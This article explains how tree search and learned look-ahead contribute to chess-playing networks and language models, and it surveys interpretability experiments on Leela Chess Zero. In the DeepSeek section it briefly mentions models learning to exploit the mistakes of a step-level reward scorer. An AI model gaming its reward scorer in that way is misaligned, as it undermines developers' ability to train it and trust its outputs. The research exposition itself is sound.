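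A better network can replace a lot of search. Leela's value network alone is only 52 Elo points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, an expected score of 43%. Monroe and colleagues later rated a newer Leela network on a scale anchored to the transformer's rating of 2299. The network rated 2374 when it chose moves by policy and 2466 when it chose them by value.

Search also narrows the difference between networks. In Monroe and colleagues' tournament without search, the new network was 278 to 298 points ahead of an older convolutional network of about the same size. With both networks in the full engine, the lead fell to somewhat more than 100 points. Draws may explain part of this drop, since they are common between top engines and bring their ratings closer together. The new network still benefited from search, and the full engine using it beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

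### Caveats about the transformer and its teacher

The transformer was rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that labeled its training data, so Stockfish should score about 91% against it. This gap is harder to interpret than AlphaZero's because the players differ in much more than search. Stockfish runs a deep search with a small, fast network, while the transformer is large and slow.

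The transformer's strength also depends on search, because Stockfish's search produced every training label. The experiment therefore shows how much of a search program's output a network can learn, but not whether a network could reach this level without any training data from search. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained on a teacher's answers is unlikely to become much better than the teacher.

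The transformer learned more than a list of positions. It completely solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles in the test set, only 1.33% of which started from a position in the training data. Its rating rose with size, but with diminishing returns, from 2025 at 9 million parameters to 2259 at 136 million and 2299 at 270 million. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a still larger transformer would catch up with Stockfish.

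The players also received different inputs. The engines receive all the moves so far, while the transformer receives the current position and very little of the game's history. It therefore can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and make the game a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added code that treats such a move as a draw, but the transformer still can't avoid a repetition several moves in advance.

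The transformer may also fail to finish games it is winning. When several moves are almost certain to win, they all fall into the top range, so the transformer rates them equally. It may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and never deliver checkmate. To prevent this, the program uses Stockfish to choose the move when the top five moves all have winning chances above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this. The transformer's rating therefore includes some help from search in games it had almost won.

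The published ratings have changed. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) lists AlphaZero's policy network at 1620 and its value network at 1853, using ratings from an earlier version of Ruoss and colleagues' paper. Both are about 150 points below the current figures, although the transformer's rating is 2299 in both versions. An error of that size would not change the conclusion that search adds hundreds of points, but it could reverse the order of players with similar ratings.

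### A search program around a language model

John Schultz, Jakub Adamek and colleagues tested search on a language-model architecture in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer, with the design of Google's Gemini models, on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position. The training data included no ordinary prose, and the model can't hold a conversation. Given a position, it outputs a list of legal moves, the chances of winning after each one, and the move it chooses. It can also output the position that follows a move.

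This last ability lets the model replace the simulator. In the external version, an MCTS program outside the model runs the usual cycle, but gets each new position, its legal moves and their values from the model. The highest of those values becomes the value of the position. The prior favors the moves with the best values and reserves a small equal share for every legal move. If the model's output doesn't fit the required format, the program marks that position as infinitely bad and avoids it. Such errors were rare. Even on random chessboards unlike anything in a normal game, the model wrote the next position correctly 99.6% of the time.

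The chess rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations, 3131 with 500 and 3209 with 2,000. The 286-point gain corresponds to an expected score of about 84% against the version without search. Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 51 points on average.

These ratings use a different scale from the tournament above. Schultz and colleagues based their scale on published blitz ratings for Stockfish, and on it Ruoss and colleagues' transformer gets 2926 instead of 2299. So the 2923 rating for Schultz and colleagues' model does not mean that it would beat Leela, which is rated 2858 on the tournament's scale. They also warn that their searching model is too slow to play real blitz games. The rating differences between versions of their model are more reliable than the absolute ratings.

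The value of search varied with the game. Schultz and colleagues used a baseline of plain MCTS, which has no network and plays random games to the end. Without search, the language model was more than 1,300 points stronger than the baseline in chess but 98 points stronger in Connect Four. Adding 1,000 simulations raised the model's Connect Four rating by another 401 points, though some of this gain may come from a change in how the program reads values from the model, which added 50 points in chess. Schultz and colleagues suspect that the difference between the games reflects their complexity but say this needs more research. The difference fits Vendrov's view that search is most useful where learned heuristics save little work.

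### A search written out as text

A language model can also search by itself if it writes down each step. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a small example in which the numbers 2, 3 and 5 must be combined to make 10. The search first multiplies 2 by 5 to get 10, but the 3 is still unused, and the possible next results are 13 and 7. It returns to the start and multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, which with the remaining 5 gives 11 or 1. It then returns again, adds 2 and 3 to make 5, and adds the other 5 to reach 10. A stream of search contains all these steps as one string of text, including the dead ends and the returns to earlier states.

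Gandhi and colleagues generated such strings with simple solver programs and trained a transformer on them from scratch. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), only 57% of the 500,000 examples ended in a correct solution. The resulting model was still 25% more accurate than one trained only on the best path to each solution. Training on best paths gives a model no practice in noticing wrong steps and recovering from them. After further training on its own attempts, the model solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the solver programs could solve.

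Schultz and colleagues extended this method to chess. They built trees up to three moves deep with Stockfish's values, wrote them out as text and continued training their model on a mixture of these trees and the original data. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider at each position and how deep to search. The model then writes the tree, works the values back to the starting position and names a move, all in one response. In one example, the model first ranked a move to d6 highest, but after following its top three moves one step further, it found the only winning move, a capture on g6.

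Playing strength rose steadily with the number of tokens the model used for the search, up to trees four moves wide and two deep. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. Schultz and colleagues stopped these games as soon as one side had a decisive advantage, because this version of the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. The result is therefore better evidence about reaching a won position than about winning from one. Since the model writes this search out, it is not an example of look-ahead within one forward pass.

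### Trading training for search

If a stronger network needs less search, developers can put computing power into either training or play. Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff with AlphaZero-style agents for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that in Jones's experiments, an agent's Elo rating grew with the logarithm of its training computation, at the same rate on boards of different sizes. Jones found that computation during play could replace training computation according to a simple rule, so a lightly trained network with a long search could match a better-trained one with a short search.

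Jones suggests that each agent may in effect have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its computation, and that the agent with the best strategy wins. If so, an agent with twice its opponent's computation would win two times out of three, which is a lead of about 120 Elo points for every doubling.

Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised at first that computation in one could so easily substitute for computation in the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network for every position it might encounter. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model is based on the same idea.

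Schultz and colleagues also trained a smaller chess model, with 1 billion parameters, for fewer passes over the data, so their ratings allow a crude comparison of more training with more search. The larger model received roughly 4.3 times as much training computation and was 55 points stronger when neither used search. Increasing the simulations fourfold, from 500 to 2,000, added 78 points. In this range, a roughly fourfold increase in either training computation or simulations added a similar amount of strength. That estimate rests on only two models, and training is done once, while search requires computation at every move.

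### Why reasoning models do without an outer tree

Given these gains, an obvious plan is to build AlphaZero's loop around a general language model. The company DeepSeek tried this while developing a reasoning model, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team prompted the model to tag the steps of its reasoning so that MCTS could branch between them. It then trained the language model and a value model on the questions and answers that the search produced, and repeated the process.

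The team gives two reasons for the failure. The first is that a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each point, compared with about 30 legal moves in a chess position, and the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length. The second is that a good value model was hard to train, and the value model guides every step of the search, so it directly affects the quality of the output. In chess, the results of finished games keep correcting the value network, but a half-written argument has no comparable score. Without reliable values, the search could not produce better training data than the model already had, and the loop stopped improving.

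DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists three problems: in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step, to judge whether a step is correct, and to stop the model from learning to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Training for the released model avoids all three by using simple rules that check only the final answer and the format of each complete solution. The model performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time.

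The Countdown experiments showed that written reasoning can still serve some of the functions of a search tree, and the model itself can determine what counts as a step and how far to follow an idea.

DeepSeek's team found that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model already exists, but its attempts at the repeated self-improvement that made AlphaZero strong failed. These were one team's early attempts, and they do not show that tree search cannot work for language models. Schultz and colleagues had a good value model because Stockfish could label their data, and they name designing value functions for general conversation as an open problem.

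### Where outer search survives

Tree search remains useful where a program can check each step. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify them. A network proposes next steps, and an AlphaZero-style search explores the alternatives. Lean acts as the simulator. It rejects invalid steps, computes what remains to be proved after a valid one, and detects when the proof is complete. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

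Developers can also use search during training and leave it out of the finished system. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a tree search that found solutions ordinary sampling missed. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time. Training it this way took 5.7 times fewer processor hours than simply training for longer.

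*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a small language model connected to a Leela network so that it can read the network's activations. In each round of training, Queen explains a position, names three promising moves and explains the position after each one. Another language model merges the three later explanations into a new explanation of the first position. A program then discards any merged explanation that Stockfish rates below the original, and Queen trains on the rest. After seven rounds, Queen's rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale. During a game, Queen writes its explanation and its move without calling a search program.

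Queen depends heavily on the Leela network, which rates 2987 by itself according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). The 514 in that headline comes from a test in which Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network from a version that had not yet gone through the seven rounds, not from the finished Queen. That earlier version scored 1782 with the network. A different model in their tests also received 514 after losing all 32 of its games, so the figure is best read as the bottom of their scale.

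### How well general language models play

General-purpose language models are far weaker than engines at chess, but they improved quickly during 2026. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates amateur players, and some lost to an opponent that chose random moves. The conference paper appeared in July 2026, but the models were older. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100* lists ratings, apparently from the same tests, that date from September 2025 and cover models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

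Newer models have passed that level. The chessbenchllm leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, covers models released up to November 2026 and puts Maia-1100 at 1628. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (November) has the highest rating of any language model at 2243, which the leaderboard estimates is equivalent to about 2130 in over-the-board chess, the level of a strong club player. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September) is rated 1996, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (November) is rated 1867.

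These numbers are uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games at that setting, and its 95% interval runs from 2038 to 2449. Ratings also differ between tests. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071. The leaderboard gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a similar rating of 2178 but rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587. The test rules may explain some of this difference. chessbenchllm shows the model the board and the previous moves, allows one retry after an illegal move and counts a second illegal move as a loss.

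Language models still have trouble keeping track of the board. *chessbench-llm-failures* (July 2026) scored models on how consistently they preserve the position, a test on which a person who knows the rules would score about 1. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.915, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) reported in December that no frontier model reached 40% at finding the single best move in a position. Five experienced human players, each given 20 of the puzzles, solved between 40% and 75%.

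The leaderboard also contains a comparison that is closer to the engine experiments, because it lists several models both with and without written reasoning.

| Model (release) | Without reasoning | With high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 487, 59 games | 1430, 39 games |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 175, 30 games | 1010, 17 games |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 645, 68 games | 1072, 62 games |
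| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 172, 8 games | 1148, 30 games |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 103, 20 games | 378, 38 games |

Reasoning helped every model in the table. The gain was often larger than AlphaZero's gain from 400 simulations, though the rating scales are not the same. More reasoning did not always help further. GPT-5.5 scored 523 at low effort, 378 at high effort, and 501 at its highest setting. By contrast, Schultz and colleagues found steady gains when they trained a model specifically to write search trees.

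GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old model from September 2023, is an exception. It writes no reasoning but still has a rating of 1643, the highest of any language model on the list that answers directly. Ruoss and colleagues had measured its rating at 1755 against bots on Lichess, giving it the game so far in standard chess notation and having it continue the text with the next move. Chess skill in a single forward pass seems to depend more on a model's training data and the format of the question than on its general capability.

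### What playing strength reveals about planning

Turning search on and off shows how much it contributes to a player's strength. If a player gets stronger with more simulations, or with more tokens of written search, the extra computation helps. The same test is much less informative about how the player works with search off, when it may or may not look ahead within its layers.

Systems that choose moves in very different ways can also get similar puzzle scores. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles without tree search, and AlphaZero solved 95.6% using tree search with 400 simulations. In the tournament, however, AlphaZero was 171 Elo points stronger. A puzzle has one correct solution, and the player knows there is something to find. A game also includes many quiet positions, and a single mistake can lose it.

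Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed, reasoning that a deeper network can compute more steps of a search. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, and it fell slightly with 32. A network that looks ahead internally could produce the improvement from 4 to 16 layers, but so could one that builds complicated patterns out of simple ones. Neither explanation predicts that 2 layers would do better than 4.

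A network's success in a particular game does not establish that it planned ahead. Monroe and Chalmers tested a network without search on a famous game in which Nigel Short marched his king up the board over four consecutive moves to join the attack on Jan Timman's king. The network picked the right king move every time, and it is unlikely to have memorized the game because it had trained on engine self-play. But it chose each move separately, based on the current position, so it could have found all four whether or not it represented the king's destination at the start.

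In another position, the same network, without any tree search, found the only move that held a draw and put the probability of a draw at 76%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still wrongly judged the game clearly lost for the defender. The defender had built a fortress, a setup that the opponent can't break down, and a search that stops after a limited number of moves can miss that the opponent will never make progress.

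Signs that a player lacks a plan are also unreliable. The transformer's habit of switching between winning plans suggests that it does not commit to one. Schultz and colleagues eliminated the same habit by training their model to copy the engine's preferred move at the end of its list. The model then finished won games, but this consistency came from the training labels, so it is not evidence that the model had started to plan.

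When a model writes down its intended continuation, a researcher can check the moves against an engine. In Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) argues that the company's models rely on pattern recognition and intuition, citing references to pawn structure and king safety in their written thoughts. These references support the claim only if the written thoughts reflect how the models choose moves, which needs separate evidence.

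Bhaskar and colleagues found that in 1,000 positions from human games, Queen's first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but its whole predicted line did so only 66.6% of the time. In about three positions out of ten, Queen chose an acceptable move and followed it with a flawed continuation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did this in about a quarter of positions. In those cases, the models can't have found the move by correctly working out the line they wrote, and learning how they did find it requires experiments on their activations.

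## Experiments on look-ahead inside a chess network

Several researchers have examined the activations of Leela Chess Zero's policy network with search switched off, because games alone can't show whether a network looks ahead.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) showed that in some positions the network looks ahead within a single forward pass. Later experiments found that the network can compute a winning line and still play a different move.

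### One token for each square

Leela's transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token with its own list of activations. The policy head computes a move's score from only two of these lists, those for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores later moves on the squares they involve. If so, when the winning line ends with a rook landing on h4, the activations for h4 should matter more than those for an unrelated square.

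Attention is also easy to map onto the board. Each layer has 24 attention heads. Each head has a 64 by 64 table, and each entry describes the flow of information from one square to another, such as from h4 to g6. Chess engines can supply the correct line of play, so researchers know in advance which future moves to look for.

The original network takes as input the current position and the seven before it. Jenner and colleagues wanted to use altered positions, which have no history, so they fine-tuned the network to behave the same with or without one. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original.

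### Choosing positions that require look-ahead

The network may evaluate many positions without looking ahead, as strong human players do, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that are hard to evaluate that way. They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both players.

The experiments used only puzzles in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each move the player has to find a probability of at most 10%, while the full network gave each of those moves at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because an unpredictable reply would leave no single continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the total, met these conditions.

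In one position, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. A network that chooses the knight move by looking ahead should represent the rook on h4 before either player has moved.

Because of the filters, the results can show that look-ahead exists, but not how often the network uses it in ordinary games. The filters also favor puzzles with sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects below are weaker in the other 17%.

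### Patching the square of a later move

Activation patching requires a slightly altered version of each puzzle. A program tried a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept changes that reduced the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely affected the small network's output, since such changes matter for a reason that simple heuristics miss.

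Jenner and colleagues then patched one square at one layer at a time and measured the drop in the log odds of the right move. The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so a drop of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

In the knight example, the altered square is h6. Patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, since the two runs have not yet diverged much elsewhere. In the middle layers, patching h4, where the rook will land, has the largest effect. In the late layers, the largest effect comes from patching g6, where the knight lands and where the policy head reads the move.

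The same sequence appears across the whole set of puzzles. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the follow-up move lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce the probability from 50% to about 37%.

The landing square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, even when it differs from the other squares. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Alternatively, hiding the opponent's best defense from the network may not make the first move look any worse.

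### Attention heads that connect present and future moves

If the network computes something about a rook on h4, that information has to reach g6 before it can affect the knight move. Patching one attention head at a time identified head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) as a likely route, since it had a much larger average effect than any other head.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 attention entries was the one that carries information from the follow-up square to the first move's square. Setting this entry to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This was a larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together. In puzzles where the first move and the reply land on different squares, however, removing the other 4,095 entries had the larger effect.

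Other heads appear to compute what the follow-up move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention resembles knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. They blocked information from leaving the follow-up square through the heads for the piece that would land there. In the knight example, this means blocking information from h4 through the rook heads, so that the network can't compute what a rook there would attack. They left the link to the rook's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

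### Reading the follow-up move with a probe

The third experiment tested whether the activations identify the follow-up move explicitly. The probe starts from the landing square of the first move, which the network's output provides. It gives every square y on the board the score

(U h(y)) · (V h(first)),

plus a constant, where h(y) is the list of activations for square y, h(first) is the list for the first move's landing square, and U and V are matrices that the researchers train. The square with the highest score is the predicted landing square of the follow-up. The calculation has the same form as the one L12H12 uses to set its attention.

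After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on. The baseline probe, on a copy of the network with random weights, was right in 15%. The 92% applies only to puzzles that have one forced line and that the network solves. In an ordinary position with several reasonable replies, there is often no single follow-up to predict.

Together, the three experiments are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles, but they do not reveal the full algorithm. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each position, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

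Hubinger and colleagues suggested that an outer search program would reduce the benefit of learning to search internally. Leela's network, which trained on the results of searches by an earlier engine, learned some look-ahead anyway.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network on lines of up to seven moves, counting both players' moves. The seventh move is therefore the fourth by the player who moves first in the line. Probes predicted the seventh move's landing square more often than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low, and Cruz suggests that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

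Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the pattern 112, the reply captures on the square of the first move and the follow-up lands elsewhere. In 123, all three moves land on different squares. L12H12 is the most important head for 112, whereas no single head has a large effect for 123. The best-understood mechanism therefore handles one common kind of tactic, in which the opponent takes a sacrificed piece, and is especially important when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, carries similar information in longer lines and responds more strongly when there is no checkmate.

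The pattern of squares also affects how much a later move matters. Patching the fifth move's landing square has a strong effect in the pattern 11223 but hardly any in 11233. The network seems to respond similarly to similar patterns, whether they occur in the first three moves or later in the line. This suggests that it reuses a general mechanism instead of learning a separate one for each number of moves ahead.

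To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network compares where the two moves lead. Such a comparison is closer to search than look-ahead along a single line, but with only two candidates, it would still count as very little search by Vendrov's standard.

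Cruz concedes that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A head that responds to a familiar arrangement of squares could pass on useful information about a future move without calculating the line step by step.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles it gets wrong and found that in many of them, an earlier layer had the right answer.

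The researchers used the logit lens, which shows what move a network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy head. In a language model, the logit lens uses activations from a single token, but Leela's policy head uses all 64 squares, so here the lens includes every activation that contributes to the move.

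The resulting players get stronger with depth, mostly in the last few layers. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, Sandmann and colleagues measured an Elo rating of 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The ranking of moves has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12. The probabilities are about equally spread out at every depth, so the layers change which moves rank highest rather than gradually concentrating probability on one move.

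Later layers sometimes replace a correct move with a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but selected puzzles that an earlier layer solves and the final output does not. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves had been played, so that it can finish the line. This produced 8,648 positions, which they call forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that pass the filters and that the network solves. Four other Leela networks of different sizes also lose solutions in this way.

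The correct move involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles and gives check in 76.9%. In 68.3% of them, the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network misses the right move in these positions because look-ahead fails, by repeating all three of Jenner and colleagues' experiments. Patching again had large effects at the follow-up square, which then shifted to the first move's square. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe found the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The causal effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, but the network gives the right move a low probability here, so the interventions have less probability to remove.

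Look-ahead may not have produced every correct answer in the earlier layers, because a layer that ranks captures highly will solve some puzzles by luck. Sandmann and colleagues checked the puzzles where patching shows look-ahead and the right move still ranks first at layer 13. In 29.9% of them, removing the one entry in L12H12 knocked the right move out of first place, so the solution depends on information about the follow-up move. In the rest, it may depend on other heads or on simpler heuristics.

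### One position, layer by layer

In one of the forgotten puzzles, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, which gives check and forces checkmate on Black's next move. According to Stockfish, every other move leaves Black clearly losing. The table gives the network's probabilities, in percent, at different depths.

| Read after | Queen takes f1 | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 | Rook to d7 |
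|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 0 | 45.7 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 6 | 47.9 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 11 | 60.3 | 23.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Final output | 5.8 | 0.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 13.3 |

The right move, a queen capture, already leads after layer 0, when the network can hardly have looked ahead. The early layers favor captures with the queen, and the losing capture on h2 is second. At layer 12, which contains L12H12, the gap between the two captures widens, and the winning one rises to 88.3%. The last two layers then reduce it to 5.8% and favor moving the queen back to c8, away from White's king.

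Look-ahead still accounts for much of the remaining 5.8%. When Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the entry in L12H12 that carries information from the follow-up square, the probability fell to 1.0%.

The network's value head also detects the win once it receives the position after the capture. It estimates Black's winning chances at 1.4% before the move, 99.8% after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat to c8. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy head chose, though it has the advantage of evaluating the position one move later.

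### A late preference for safety

Most of these losses happen in the final layer. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still leads after the last attention step and loses its lead only in the feed-forward step that follows.

To find out what the late layers favor, Sandmann and colleagues used the evaluation terms that experts wrote for an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of a player's king or the threats against the opponent. For each term c and each layer, they computed

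Σ π(m) · (c(position after m) − c(current position)),

where the sum runs over the legal moves m, and π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to a move. A positive result means that the layer tends to choose moves that increase c. The early and middle layers favor threats and attacks on the opponent's king. The late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

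The team used steering to test whether this shift causes the errors or merely accompanies them. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in the activations that most increases the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

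The steering result is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that steering simply restores a solution the network had already found. On the 10,000 puzzles, steering led the network to solve 519 it had failed and to fail 129 it had solved. Steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Nearly half of the 519 new solutions therefore came from puzzles with no earlier answer to restore. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a more aggressive network will do better on them even without restoring an earlier solution.

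Sandmann and colleagues regard caution as a sensible habit that the network learned from ordinary positions, where a sacrifice usually loses. They have not identified the components that implement it, and they ran the causal experiments on only one network.

### Tracing a move through the whole network

The experiments so far test particular squares, heads and concepts that researchers chose in advance. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the computation through every layer of BT4, a newer Leela network.

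The researchers trained a simplified substitute for each attention and feed-forward step in the network. Each substitute approximates the step's output by adding up patterns, or features, from a dictionary of 16,384, with only 30 active on any square. Many features have a recognizable meaning. For example, one is active exactly where the opponent has a knight, and another marks squares that an opposing rook defends along a row. To explain a move, the researchers removed features from the original network one at a time, kept those with the largest effect on the move's probability, and measured how they influence one another. The result is a graph that leads from the pieces on the board to the move.

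In the main example, White can deliver checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Such mistakes are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

The graph shows that the network represents the relevant facts. Three features encode that White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and a strong intervention against them reduced the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 0.7%. Another feature encodes that Black's rook does not defend h7. When Lin and colleagues altered it to indicate that the rook did, the probability fell to 9.3%.

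A white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the checkmate had lowered the network's probability for the right move. Removing the pawn from the board raised that probability to 91.7%, and leaving it in place but deleting the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pawn makes the network overvalue its defensive setup and neglect the immediate win. This result comes from one position, and their account of the steps between the pawn and the move is less certain than the effect of deleting the feature. Still, defensive considerations also suppressed a winning attack in a different network studied with a different method.

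Lin and colleagues also traced a knight sacrifice on g6 that prepares checkmate by a rook on h4. Features for the rook's attack are active on h4, and later features carry that information back to g6, as Jenner and colleagues' account predicts.

The network's two leading moves usually depend on different features. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each move and found an average overlap of 7%, which fell below 2% when the network was confident. They take this as evidence that the network evaluates moves in parallel. But some separation is to be expected, because the policy head scores each move from that move's start and end squares.

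The substitutes only approximate the outputs they imitate. On average, each one's error is less than 30% of the output's size, and each explains more than 60% of the output's variance. The least accurate substitutes, in the middle attention layers, leave a substantial share of the variance unexplained. These figures describe each step separately, so they do not measure how much of the final choice a graph captures. A graph can identify important causes but may omit others.

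### Mechanisms that move with the input

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about maps of a network. Earlier studies that Litman reviews examined where chess networks represent particular concepts. McGrath and colleagues, for instance, used probes to find when in training and at which layer AlphaZero's network comes to represent concepts such as having both bishops. Karvonen found that a language model trained only on written move sequences represents the board. Litman instead kept one network fixed and changed a single input.

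The network, Maia-3, imitates human players at a chosen rating. Litman disabled each of its 128 attention heads in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500 and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered. For moves that attack the king and another piece at once, this average increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers in the eight-layer network as the rating rose, though the network's weights stayed the same. It also increased for quiet moves and for blunders to which the network assigned lower probabilities at higher ratings, so growing confidence in a good move does not explain the shift.

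The shift in depth was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves, so it is not a simple measure of look-ahead. But because the shift occurs, researchers who locate a mechanism under one setting need to check that it is still there under another.

### What the search program corrects

The errors that Sandmann and colleagues found do not come from a flaw in Leela's training objective. The team ran the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle and looked at the visit counts that the policy head would have learned from. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network would have received the correct answer as its target if positions like these had come up in training, but they probably never did.

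The search can override the network's bias toward cautious moves because it evaluates the positions that follow each move. For the queen capture on f1, suppose the search uses the selection rule described earlier with *c* at 1.25, counts untried moves as losses, and gets the same poor value every time it returns to one of the quiet moves. It spends its first twelve visits on the three moves with the highest priors: six on the queen's move to c8, four on its move to d7 and two on the rook's move to d7. All three look lost. On the thirteenth visit it tries the capture, and the value head returns an almost certain win. Every later visit also goes to the capture, which has the most visits from the nineteenth onward. With the priors from layer 13, where the capture still has the highest prior, the search would have tried it first.

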